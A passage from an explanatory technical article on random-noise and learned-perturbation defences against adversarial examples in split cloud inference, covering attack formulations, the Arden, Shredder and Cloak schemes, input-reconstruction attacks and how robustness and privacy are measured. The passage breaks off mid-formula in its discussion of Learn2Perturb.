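# Noise defences against adversarial examples in cloud inference, and how their robustness is measured

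## Adversarial examples and classifiers that run partly in the cloud

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) mislabel it. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two pictures of a bagel that look identical to a person. A neural network labels the first a bagel and the second, which has a faint pattern added, a piano. Neural networks are the best-known case, but logistic regression and tree-based models have the same weakness. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls these evasion attacks because they target the trained model rather than its training.

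Some defences add random noise. An adversarial pattern is finely tuned, so the noise may disrupt it while leaving the image recognisable. This approach is especially appealing when a phone and a cloud server share the work of classification, because the phone may already be adding noise to protect its owner's privacy. How much the noise helps depends on where in the system the attacker is and what the attacker knows.

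### The attacker's problem

Write x for the input (for an image, a long list of pixel values), y for its correct label and f for the classifier, which gives every category a score. A loss function L measures how badly f does on x. The common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the score that f gives to the correct label, so it is near zero when the network is confidently right and grows as that score falls. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker raises it by adjusting the input:

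maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the limit on that size. The limit is needed because an attacker who may change each pixel's value by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, which no classifier could identify, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

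Researchers measure the size of δ in two main ways. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 size is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *CARTL* (2021), like many other papers, uses the common L-infinity limit of 8/255. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. For example, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

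The two limits permit different attacks. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of about 1.74. An attacker with an L2 limit of 1.74 could make that same change, or could turn one black pixel white and leave the other 1,023 unchanged. A robustness claim therefore holds only for the stated limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, since a real attacker need not keep to them. They defend the limits as a minimum test, because a classifier that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

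An attacker who can compute gradients, that is, how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel value, has a direct way to attack the problem. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L))

∇L is the gradient at the current image, α is the step size, and Π returns the image to the permitted region if a step takes it outside. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues tested with 20 steps of two pixel levels each, with the total change limited to eight levels.

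PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the loss was nearly the same at all the peaks it reached. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the worst case on those networks. But those networks had no noise in them, so their gradient at a given point was the same every time.

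Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one random disturbance in a billion. A tester who tries a million random disturbances has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker can search for the failure instead of sampling at random. Good behaviour under random noise is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour under attack, which matters for any defence that relies on randomness.

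### Why the network is split, and where noise can enter

Large networks run slowly on a phone and drain its battery. Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia (2021), in *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications*, cite an object detector with 52 million parameters that took seconds per image even on strong embedded hardware, and networks designed for mobile devices that lost as much as 6.4% in accuracy compared with a large standard one. Phones have improved since, but networks have also grown, and *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) still gives their computing demands as the reason for moving work off the device. Providers also often prefer not to give every customer a copy of a valuable model.

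Sending the whole input to the cloud relieves the device of computing but depends on a wireless link that can be slow or erratic. Split inference is a compromise in which the device runs the first layers of the network and the cloud runs the rest. The device turns the input x into a set of intermediate numbers called features, z = H(x), and sends them to the cloud, which returns the answer T(z). In most networks, as Matsubara and colleagues explain, the features become smaller than the original image only in the later layers, so a cut that saves bandwidth leaves most of the computing on the device. Many designs therefore insert a bottleneck, a narrow layer near the start that compresses the data for transmission.

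Noise can enter such a system at three places, which one line can show:

answer = T(H(x + n₁) + n₂ + n₃)

With client-side noise, the device may add n₁ to the raw input or n₂ to the features before it sends them. With server-side noise, the cloud may add n₃ to the features when they arrive or inject noise deeper in its own layers. The noise may come from a fixed distribution such as the Gaussian, or it may be a learned perturbation, whose values or distribution the designer finds by training. *Not Just Privacy* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes Arden, a system that blanks out part of the input and adds random noise to the features on the phone to protect privacy. Noise in any of these places reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues report the usual pattern for Gaussian noise layers, in which more noise increases robustness but lowers this accuracy.

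### Four adversaries

Noise can disrupt an attacker's perturbation only if it comes after the perturbation. In a classifier that runs partly in the cloud, the order depends on the attacker.

An attacker may tamper with the image before an honest device processes it, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign or circulating a doctored picture. The device then runs its layers and adds its noise as designed, and the cloud computes T(H(x + δ) + n). This is the case in which client-side noise has a fair chance of working as a defence against adversarial examples, because the attacker must choose δ without knowing which noise the device will draw.

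Client-side noise does not stop an attacker who controls the client, such as a phone's owner who wants to get a forbidden picture past a content filter. The cloud receives a list of numbers and ordinarily cannot check how the sender produced them. The owner can alter the app to send H(x + δ) without noise, or can draw a thousand noisy samples locally and send the one that best serves the attack. Server-side noise still acts after the attack, because the cloud adds it to whatever arrives.

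*Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) studies an interceptor who changes the features in transit between device and cloud without either side noticing. The cloud then computes T(H(x) + n + δ). The client's noise is already in the message when the attack begins, so it cannot disturb δ. An interceptor who reads the message before changing it also sees the noisy features and can fit δ to them. Noise that the cloud adds on arrival would still come after δ and so could disturb it. The limit ε is also harder to interpret for features than for pixels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, but features have no natural range, so a change of 0.03 may be large in one network and trivial in another. Zhang and colleagues assume an insecure connection, but a real system can use ordinary message authentication, which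 is an easier remedy than noise and exposes any change made in transit.

In the honest-but-curious model, the attacker is the cloud server itself, which runs its part of the network correctly and returns the right answer but tries to learn private facts from the features it receives. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) give such a server images paired with their features, which it uses to train a second network to turn features back into images. This attack involves no perturbation, so the noise cannot come before or after one. Server-side noise is useless here because the curious server adds it, but client-side noise reaches the features before the cloud sees them, as privacy requires.

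This last adversary poses a privacy threat, which NIST classifies separately from attacks that make a model give wrong answers. The test for it measures how closely the reconstructed picture resembles the original, not how often the model misclassifies. A system can pass either test and fail the other. For example, features may be too garbled for anyone to reconstruct a face from them but still lie close to the boundary between two labels, where a small perturbation changes the model's answer.

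Privacy defences can also seem stronger than they are when tested only against attacks that ignore them. Leggio and colleagues studied vision transformers, which split an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Shuffling the tokens before transmission seemed to protect the image. It reduced the average similarity between a standard attack's reconstructions and the originals from 0.700 to 0.246, where 1 means identical. But the tokens still contained information about their original positions, and an attack that first predicted those positions and reordered the tokens undid most of the protection.

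### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and the defence and can compute gradients through both. Attackers seldom have this access to a commercial service, but assuming they do tests the defence against the worst case.

An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without access to the target. The attacker trains a substitute network on similar data, runs a white-box attack on the substitute and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the target. This often works because networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, even when their designs differ.

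In a query attack, the attacker sees only the answers to the inputs they send, roughly as a paying customer of a cloud service would. If the answers include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient one pixel value at a time, by raising the value by a small amount h, then lowering the original value by h, and dividing the difference between the two scores by 2h. Doing this for every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries per gradient. Later methods use fewer queries by probing random directions. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

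*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that papers use "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for several different sets of assumptions, so a careful evaluation spells out what the attacker can see. For a noise defence, the sensible assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a small replaceable secret is public. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to randomness. Noise that the defender draws afresh for each input is a legitimate secret as long as the attacker is allowed to know its distribution, but a single random vector that the defender reuses is a poor one, since an attacker may be able to work it out from the system's answers. Designers of learned perturbations need to consider this risk if they train one pattern and then reuse it.

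Attacks differ in whether they make use of what the attacker knows about the defence. A fixed attack runs as published, whatever defence is being tested. To design an adaptive attack, the attacker considers why the defence might work and looks for a way round it. NIST includes adaptive attacks in its definition of white-box, but in practice a white-box test isn't always adaptive. A tester with complete access to a noisy model can run standard PGD on it, taking each gradient from a single draw of the noise. Each draw gives a slightly different direction, so the attack makes erratic progress, and the tester can then report that the defence held. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Carlini and colleagues hold that resistance to fixed attacks is necessary but shows very little else, and that an evaluation without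 adaptive attacks is fundamentally flawed.

### Three numbers

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier gets right with the defence switched on. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack and limit. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack causes the error the attacker wants.

In a test on 1,000 images, a classifier with the defence on gets 900 right, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The tester then attacks every image within 8/255, and the classifier gets 630 right, for a robust accuracy of 63%. The attack's success rate against this same defence depends on what one counts. If the 100 images the classifier already had wrong stay wrong, the attack has flipped 270 of the 900 it had right, or 30%. Some papers count every wrong answer after the attack, which makes 370 in 1,000, or 37%. If the attacker wanted one particular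 wrong label, say "piano", and got it on 90 of the 900, the success rate is 10%.

Robust accuracy depends just as much on the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a method known as adversarial training, and attacked it in several ways under the same L-infinity limit of eight pixel levels. The spread in accuracy across these attacks illustrates the dependence, although the figures date from 2017 and don't show how well the best defences perform now.

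| Attack on the same network | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independent copy with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

A tester who tried only the weakest transfer attack would have concluded that adversarial examples lower this network's accuracy by barely a percentage point. The 45.8% figure is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since an untried attack might reduce accuracy further.

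## Noise added on the device to protect privacy

Designers of split inference systems first added noise on the client device to hide the input image from a curious cloud server. They therefore measured how much the server could still learn about the image and how accurate the classifier remained. These systems are relevant to adversarial examples because they show how much noise a classifier can tolerate. One of them, Arden, also trains its network to handle the noise with a method that closely resembles adversarial training.

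### How Arden perturbs the features

For image tasks, Wang and colleagues took the first three layers of a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and put them on the phone. These layers stay frozen, so the provider can retrain or replace the cloud part without touching the phone. The phone processes each input in five steps:

1. It masks the input by setting a share μ of its items (for an image, pixels) to zero, either at random or where the user chooses.
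2. It runs the local layers up to the point where the noise will go in.
3. It finds the largest feature, ignoring signs. If that exceeds a bound B, it divides all the features by the same factor so that the largest becomes B.
4. It adds independent noise to every feature, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale b = B/σ.
5. It runs any remaining local layers and sends the result to the cloud.

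For example, with B = 2, step 3 turns the features 3, −1 and 0.5 into 2, −0.67 and 0.33. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails than the Gaussian, and its standard deviation is about 1.4 times its scale. A larger σ means less noise here, and σ is not a standard deviation.

Steps 3 and 4 aim at differential privacy, a formal limit on what a random output can reveal about one item of the input. Take two inputs that differ in a single item. A system has a privacy budget of ε if no output is more than e^ε times as likely under one of these inputs as under the other, so a small budget means strong privacy. (This ε has nothing to do with the limit on an attacker's perturbation, which happens to share the letter.)

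To choose the amount of noise, a designer needs the sensitivity, which is the furthest that changing one item can move the output. This is hard to estimate for a neural network, and a cautious guess would call for so much noise that the features became useless. The bound B gets round the difficulty, because a number that always lies between −B and B can't move by more than 2B. Wang and colleagues derive this budget:

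ε = ln[(1 − μ)e^(2σ/Λ) + μ]

Λ describes how strongly the local layers after the noise amplify it, and equals 1 if there are no such layers. For μ = 0.1 and σ/Λ = 1, the bracket is 0.9 × 7.39 + 0.1 = 6.75, which gives a budget of about 1.91, compared with 2 without masking. Nearly all the formal protection therefore comes from the noise. Blanking out a tenth of the picture adds very little, and even blanking out half would lower the budget only to 1.43.

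### What the guarantee covers

The proof behind this formula treats the output as one number between −B and B. But the phone sends many features, each with its own noise, and the server sees all of them. When the noise is independent, the likelihood ratios multiply, so their exponents add. If changing one pixel can move d features by 2B each, the sensitivity of the whole vector is 2Bd, and the budget without masking is 2σd instead of 2σ. With σ = 1 and 1,000 features, a stated budget of 2 could actually be 2,000, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

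That is the worst case, and the total movement could be much smaller, because a pixel normally affects only nearby features in the early layers of an image network. But Arden's rescaling partly undoes this advantage. Wang and colleagues suggest setting B to the median, over the training data, of each input's largest feature. About half of all inputs then need rescaling, and in those inputs, changing a pixel that affects the largest feature also changes every other feature. So 2B is a correct bound for each feature, but not for the whole vector. A guarantee for the whole message would need a bound on the sum of the changes across all features, and noise scaled to that bound.

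Separately, Λ can make the formula overstate privacy. Suppose the layers after the noise simply double every value, so that Λ = 2. The formula then halves the exponent, as if privacy had improved, but the server can divide by two and recover exactly what it would have received without the doubling. The error arises because the proof accounts for how much the later layers amplify the noise but ignores that they amplify the features too. The proof also replaces those layers with a linear approximation that is accurate only when the noise is small.

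The published privacy budgets assume noise at the last local layer, where Λ = 1, so only the problem with multiple coordinates affects them. They are 0.7 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 3.7 for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 3.5 for CIFAR-10. For an app that predicts a user's mood, they are 7.8 with typing patterns and 9.8 with accelerometer readings. Even if correct, a budget of 9.8 allows an output to be about 18,000 times as likely under one input as under its neighbour.

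### Training the cloud network to expect noise

A cloud network that has learned only from clean features copes badly with noisy ones. Wang and colleagues therefore train it on three versions of each feature vector: the clean features z, a noisy copy z̃, and the noisy copy with an extra push r in the most harmful direction. The training loss is

λ · J(z) + (1 − λ) · [J(z̃) + J(z̃ + r)]

where J is the classification loss and λ sets the weight on clean features. Their reason for the extra push is that training can't cover every noise pattern a phone might draw, and the network may still have blind spots between the patterns it has seen. They pose this as a min-max problem:

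minimise over the weights: the maximum of J(z̃ + r) over all r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ η

The inner maximization finds the perturbation r, of length at most η, that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point. Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Arden approximates the loss as linear near the noisy features z̃. The worst perturbation is then a step of length η along the gradient, r = η · g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z̃. This method is similar to FGSM, but it limits the L2 norm instead of the L-infinity norm and perturbs features instead of pixels.

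The table gives Arden's accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. "Ordinary training" means that the cloud network learned from clean features alone.

| Set-up | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Mood, typing | Mood, accelerometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data sent to the cloud | 98.21 | 93.24 | 87.42 | 85.45 | 82.36 |
| Local layers, no noise, ordinary training | 97.44 | 91.18 | 83.18 | 84.09 | 81.44 |
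| Local layers, masking and noise, ordinary training | 50.17 | 40.93 | 32.73 | 60.20 | 57.19 |
| Local layers, masking and noise, noisy training | 98.16 | 90.02 | 79.52 | 83.55 | 80.05 |

Noisy training recovers nearly all the lost accuracy on MNIST, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 remains almost eight points below that of the network that receives raw data. About half of that gap comes from the frozen local layers, which lower accuracy by four points before any noise is added.

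The network also adapts to the amount of noise it trained with. Accuracy usually peaked near the agreed noise strength and fell on either side of it, though mostly by less than 10%. With a small λ, accuracy was unexpectedly low when the phone added no noise, because the network had adapted to noisy inputs.

Wang and colleagues tested privacy by training a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore clean pictures from corrupted ones, to reconstruct the input. It recovered rough likenesses under weak noise but hardly anything at the strength they used for MNIST (b = 5 with 10% masking). They judged the reconstructions from sample pictures and tried no other attack.

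In a demonstration with a Huawei phone and a laptop standing in for the cloud server, Arden cut response time by an average of 60% compared with running each of four complete networks on the phone. GoogLeNet, a large network that took 36 seconds to process 100 pictures, raises that average considerably. Compared with MobileNet, a network designed for phones, Arden saved about 20% of the time and 54% of the energy.

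### Shredder learns the noise and leaves the network alone

Arden requires the provider to retrain the cloud network. Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2020), in *Shredder*, keep every weight of an existing network frozen and train the noise instead. They start with a random noise value for each feature and adjust these values by gradient descent to minimise

cross-entropy − α · Σ|nᵢ|

The first term keeps the classifier accurate, and the second rewards large noise. Training therefore increases the noise wherever the classifier can tolerate it, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

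Once accuracy on held-out data is good enough, Shredder fits a Laplace distribution to the learned values. It stores the distribution's two parameters and the rank order of the values, then discards the values. It repeats this until it has 20 distributions. For each new input, the device picks one at random, draws fresh samples and arranges them in the stored order. If the learned values were 3.2, 4.8, 7.3 and 1.5, the third position always gets the largest new sample and the fourth the smallest. The device adds the result to the features, and the cloud needs no indication that noise is present.

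Mireshghallah and colleagues tested Shredder on five image classifiers and one text classifier. They report that it removed 74.70% of the mutual information between the input and the transmitted features, with an average accuracy loss of 1.58%. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. The 74.70% figure matches the result for a single network, VGG-16. The six published reductions range from 61.83% to 93.74% and have a slightly lower average, about 72.1%. The reported average accuracy loss does match the six published results.

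A bigger limitation is that mutual information is an average, so, as Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge, it guarantees no particular amount of privacy to any individual user. Their mathematical argument that the noise is optimal also assumes that the features follow independent Laplace distributions. This can't be true of a layer whose outputs are never negative, and such layers are common in these networks.

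The stored order also makes the noise more predictable, even though the device draws fresh samples each time. When a device sorts thousands of samples from one distribution, the sorted list is almost the same each time. With 10,000 features, a value in the middle 80% of the list typically varies between draws by only 1% to 3% of the distribution's scale. Shredder's noise is therefore close to a random choice among 20 fixed patterns. A server that obtained the stored orders could try subtracting each pattern in turn, an attack that Mireshghallah and colleagues did not test.

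### One noise pattern for everyone, or one per picture

Cloak, which *Not All Features Are Equal* (2020) introduced and which comes from largely the same team as Shredder, can work directly on the input image. Training finds a noise level for each pixel, a mask b of zeros and ones, and a set of fill values m. The device then sends

x′ = (x + v) · b + m, where v is Gaussian noise with the learned levels

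The cloud receives a noisy version of each pixel where the mask is one, and only the fill value where the mask is zero. The device draws new noise v each time, but the noise levels, mask and fill values are the same for every picture.

That is a handicap when the important part of the picture moves about. A service that detects smiles needs to see the mouth, and the mouth is in a different place in each photograph, so a fixed mask has to leave a large area uncovered. Kariyappa, Dia and Qureshi (2021), in *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection*, let a small network on the device choose the noise for each picture. It examines the input and gives every pixel value a weight w between 0 and 1, and the device sends

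x′ = w · x + (1 − w) · v, where v is standard Gaussian noise

A weight near 1 preserves the pixel value and a weight near 0 replaces it with noise. The device's network and the cloud's classifier train together on the loss

cross-entropy − λ · Σ ln(1 − wᵢ)

The second term grows without limit as a weight approaches 1, so the device's network learns to preserve a value only when the gain in accuracy outweighs this penalty. For smile detection, it learned to keep the area around the mouth, in the green channel only, and to cover the rest. The extra computation is about 5% of the classifier's own for the small digit networks and under 0.5% for the larger ones.

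To measure privacy, Kariyappa and colleagues trained a second classifier on the noisy images to extract something the user had not agreed to reveal. On MNIST, the user agreed to reveal whether a digit was below five, but not which digit it was. With the agreed task at 98% accuracy, the second classifier identified the digit 97.8% of the time under Cloak and 48% under adaptive noise. They retrained the provider's classifier for both methods, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. Still, 48% is well above the roughly 20% that someone who knew only whether the digit was below five would get by guessing among the five remaining digits.

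### Reconstructing the input in spite of the noise

He, Zhang and Lee (2020), in *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge–Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, tested plain noise against a server that tries to recover the whole picture. Their white-box attacker knows the device's layers and searches for an image whose features match those it received, favouring smooth images. They scored the results by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures, and considered anything above 0.3 recognisable. On MNIST without noise, the attack scored 1.00 when the device ran only the first convolutional layer and 0.60 when it ran both convolutional layers.

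They then added Gaussian or Laplace noise to either the input or the features. To keep accuracy above 95%, they had to keep the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise below 0.8. At that level the reconstructions still scored above 0.4, so the pictures were worse but still recognisable. The result is less decisive on their other measure, the signal-to-error ratio, where the guaranteed level was 8.5 decibels, below the 10 they associate with a recognisable picture. They did not test Shredder, but said its specially designed noise might also fail.

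He et al. recommended dropout instead, in which the device sets a random share of the features to zero. Dropout brought the similarity below 0.25 while keeping MNIST accuracy above 95%, and it did the same on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy loss of less than 0.8%. But the attacker in these tests searched for an image that matched the features it received, without accounting for the changes the device had made to them.

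In *How Breakable Is Privacy*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later tested an attacker who learns from the perturbed features. They ran two of the four convolutional blocks of a CIFAR-10 network on the device, then attacked it by searching for a matching image and by training a generative decoder to turn features back into images.

| Defence | Accuracy | Similarity, search attack | Similarity, decoder |
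|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.28% | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.8 | 74.85% | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| Dropping 80% of the features | 21.18% | 0.961 | 0.948 |

The noise lowered accuracy by more than 13 points, yet the reconstructions were still close to the originals. Dropout at this rate made the classifier nearly useless and still didn't hide the picture. The two studies used different networks and noise settings, so their numbers can't be compared directly. But Liu and colleagues give a general explanation for the decoder's success, which is that a decoder trained on noisy features learns to remove the noise, as a denoising autoencoder does. Noisy training of the kind Arden uses might recover some of the lost accuracy, but it changes only the cloud's layers, so the features sent to the cloud would be as easy to decode as before.

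The decoder in this test had a strong advantage because it trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from the same distribution as the victim's. But attacks now take less effort. *What Your Features Reveal* describes a black-box attack that reconstructs an image in a single pass through a trained network, while earlier diffusion-based attacks needed many sampling steps. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Split to Share*, conclude that adding noise to features is no longer sufficient, because the server still receives a complete representation. They divide the features among several servers that must not collude, and use noise as one of six ways to scramble each share.

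*CapRecover* (2025) presents an attack on the features of vision-language models and proposes a defence in which the device adds Gaussian noise at one layer and removes it at the next, before transmission. It reports that this effectively degrades reconstruction with under 1% added overhead. But if the device removes the noise exactly, the cloud receives the same features as it would without the defence, so the noise could protect only the values inside the device.

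The depth of the device's part does much to determine how much noise a system needs. Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, point out that ordinary differential privacy is a poor fit for split inference because it asks that the outputs for any two inputs be hard to tell apart, while a classifier depends on telling them apart. They work instead with measures of how precisely the features pin down the input. For one of these, which limits a quantity called dFIL, the required noise has standard deviation

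σ = √(Tr(JᵀJ) / (d · dFIL))

where J collects the rates at which each feature responds to each input value, d is the number of input values, and Tr(JᵀJ) is the sum of the squares of all those rates. A device that runs only a few layers passes on a great deal of detail about the picture, and the formulas then tend to demand heavy noise. The layers that would filter out the detail are the ones a weak phone can't afford to run. Deng and colleagues therefore discard information before they add noise, starting with the low-frequency parts of the image that people rely on to recognise it, and report a better balance of privacy and accuracy than earlier methods.

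### Why tolerance of noise is not robustness

Arden's 98.16% on MNIST is clean accuracy. The reconstruction scores and Kariyappa's second classifier measure privacy. None of these tests used adversarial examples, so none of them measures robust accuracy.

The amount of random noise a classifier tolerates does not show how robust it is to adversarial examples. Suppose its score is a linear function of d features, with gradient g. Adding independent noise with standard deviation s to each feature typically shifts the score by s‖g‖, because most of the small effects cancel. An attacker who perturbs the input along g gets the same shift with a perturbation of length s, whereas the random noise has a length of about s√d. With 10,000 features, the noise is about 100 times as long as a deliberate perturbation with the same effect.

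Arden's extra push r addresses this because it follows the gradient. In the MNIST experiments, each feature receives noise with a standard deviation of about 7.1, while η limits r to a total length of 5 across all features. On the linear estimate, the two have effects of similar size. But the push is a single step that starts from the features. Wang and colleagues don't report how far a pixel change of 8/255 can move those features, so η = 5 can't be converted into a limit on changes to the image. The privacy budget doesn't provide such a limit either. Differential privacy can lead to a proof of robustness, but that proof applies to the average answer over many draws of noise, and Arden uses only one draw for each answer.

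Learned noise has a further weakness as a defence against adversarial examples because it is trained to leave the classifier's answer unchanged. In Shredder and adaptive noise injection, this training concentrates the noise where the classifier is least sensitive, but adversarial perturbations do their damage where it is most sensitive. In the smile detector, the noise would drown out a perturbation on the cheek but let one on the mouth reach the cloud almost intact. The device also computes the noise weights from the picture it is given, so anyone who tampers with the picture can influence where the noise goes.

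## Noise and learned perturbations tested against fixed attacks

Arden and Shredder add noise for privacy, but other researchers have designed noise as a defence against adversarial examples and tested it, mostly against fixed attacks. Noise often does well in these tests, partly because many standard attacks produce adversarial examples that small changes easily disrupt.

### Why a random push can undo an attack

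Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The best known is the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which minimises the perturbation's L2 norm while forcing a wrong answer. Its adversarial examples end up just past the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes. Adding a little random noise often moves such an example back across the boundary. The original image usually lies further from the boundary, so the same noise doesn't change its label.

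A linear classifier shows both the effect and its limit. Suppose it adds up the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image with a weight of 1 each, subtracts a constant, and gives the correct label whenever the score is above zero. An attacker can push an image with a score of 10 just below zero by lowering every value by slightly more than 10/3,072, which is less than one of the 255 steps in a stored image. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to each value then changes the score with a standard deviation of about 1.7. This restores the adversarial example's correct label about half the time and almost never changes the original image's label, because the original score is nearly six standard deviations above zero.

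If the attacker now uses the whole limit of 8/255, the 3,072 changes together lower the score by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, to −86. The noise still moves it by only about 1.7, because most of its effects cancel. The attack therefore moves the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far as one standard deviation of noise with the same size per pixel. To match the attack, the noise would need a standard deviation of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make the picture unrecognisable.

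Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. In general, the ratio is the sum of the weights' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It falls to 10 if only 100 values have nonzero weights, all equal, and to 1 if only one value does.

In a linear classifier, symmetric noise can return an adversarial example at most half the time, because everything beyond the boundary has the wrong label. Deep networks often do much better. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, relate this to how the score for a label changes when noise n is added to an input x:

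f(x + n) ≈ f(x) + n · ∇f(x) + ½ nᵀHn

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the score curves. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that adversarial examples close to their originals tend to have larger gradients and stronger curvature than natural images, so noise changes their scores more. Recovery rates well above half suggest that these examples lie in thin regions that the model mislabels, with the correct label on most sides.

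### The size of the noise matters more than its type

Dziedzic and Krishnan compared defences by making adversarial examples against undefended networks, then applying each defence to the examples before classification. They used PGD and C&W attacks tuned to keep the adversarial perturbation small. The defences included Gaussian noise, uniform noise, rounding colours to fewer levels, and two kinds of compression.

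Without a defence, the networks correctly classified 93.56% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 76.13% of clean ImageNet images, but none of the attacked images. At its best setting, each defence raised accuracy on attacked images to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The defences all worked best when they moved the image by nearly the same L2 distance. That distance therefore mattered much more than whether a defence used Gaussian noise, uniform noise or no randomness at all.

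Because of this similarity, an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use can still make a larger perturbation that takes the image well past the boundary. The defender then has to add more noise, which eventually ruins ordinary images too. Dziedzic and Krishnan report that the larger perturbations are still imperceptible. They also found that attacks designed for these defences leave almost no robustness unless the network was trained with the perturbations.

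Noise helped much less in an earlier test by Qin and Vucinic (2018), in *Noisy Computations during Inference*. They studied noise because analogue circuits could run neural networks on little power but compute imprecisely. To imitate such circuits, they multiplied the values inside a network by random factors with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. They made adversarial examples on one adversarially trained network and transferred them to another, which ran with the noise.

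| σ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.40% | 66.52% |
| 0.1 | 97.79% | 67.65% |
| 0.2 | 97.90% | 67.43% |
| 0.3 | 97.71% | 66.57% |
| 0.4 | 97.00% | 63.39% |

The best gains are 0.5 percentage points on MNIST and 1.13 on CIFAR-10, or about 50 and 113 images in test sets of 10,000. Qin and Vucinic chose the best σ from the same results they report, so the real gains may be slightly smaller. Their PGD attack raised the loss as far as it could within the perturbation limit instead of stopping at the decision boundary, which probably explains much of the contrast with the recovery rates of 85% and 70%. The target networks had also been adversarially trained, which left less room for noise to improve robustness.

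### Training the noise along with the network

As with Arden, a network has to train with noise to tolerate much of it. When Dziedzic and Krishnan added noise to a network's weights only at test time, a standard deviation of 0.01 gave no robustness and 0.02 reduced its accuracy to chance. Training with the noise let them raise the standard deviation to 0.07, which improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

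Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) leaves the amount of noise to training. He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, replace each value v in a layer with

v + α · η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's own values, and α is a number that the network learns for that layer. PNI can perturb the input, the features or the weights, and it worked best on the weights. Each α starts at 0.25, so the noise is at first a quarter as large as the spread of the weights.

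Ordinary training removes this noise, because noise raises the loss on clean images. Every α ended below 0.01, and PGD reduced accuracy to zero. He and colleagues therefore combined PNI with adversarial training, weighting the losses on clean and adversarial images equally. They had to keep the noise on while PGD made the training examples. When the noise was off during that step, the trained network reached only 71.00% accuracy on clean images and 18.11% under PGD.

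In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) object that PNI's noise still shrinks towards zero during training, and that adversarial training only partly prevents this. PNI's published values largely support this claim. In a 20-layer network trained by the full method, the first five layers ended with α between 0.049 and 0.771, but the other fifteen ended at 0.033 or less. Only one layer ended with more noise than it started with.

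Learn2Perturb adds noise to the features after each convolution, the operation that applies small filters across an image. Every feature has its own noise level θ. Training alternates between two steps: it updates the network's weights with the noise levels fixed, then updates the noise levels with the weights fixed. To keep the noise from vanishing, the second step minimises

classification loss − γ · √θ / τ

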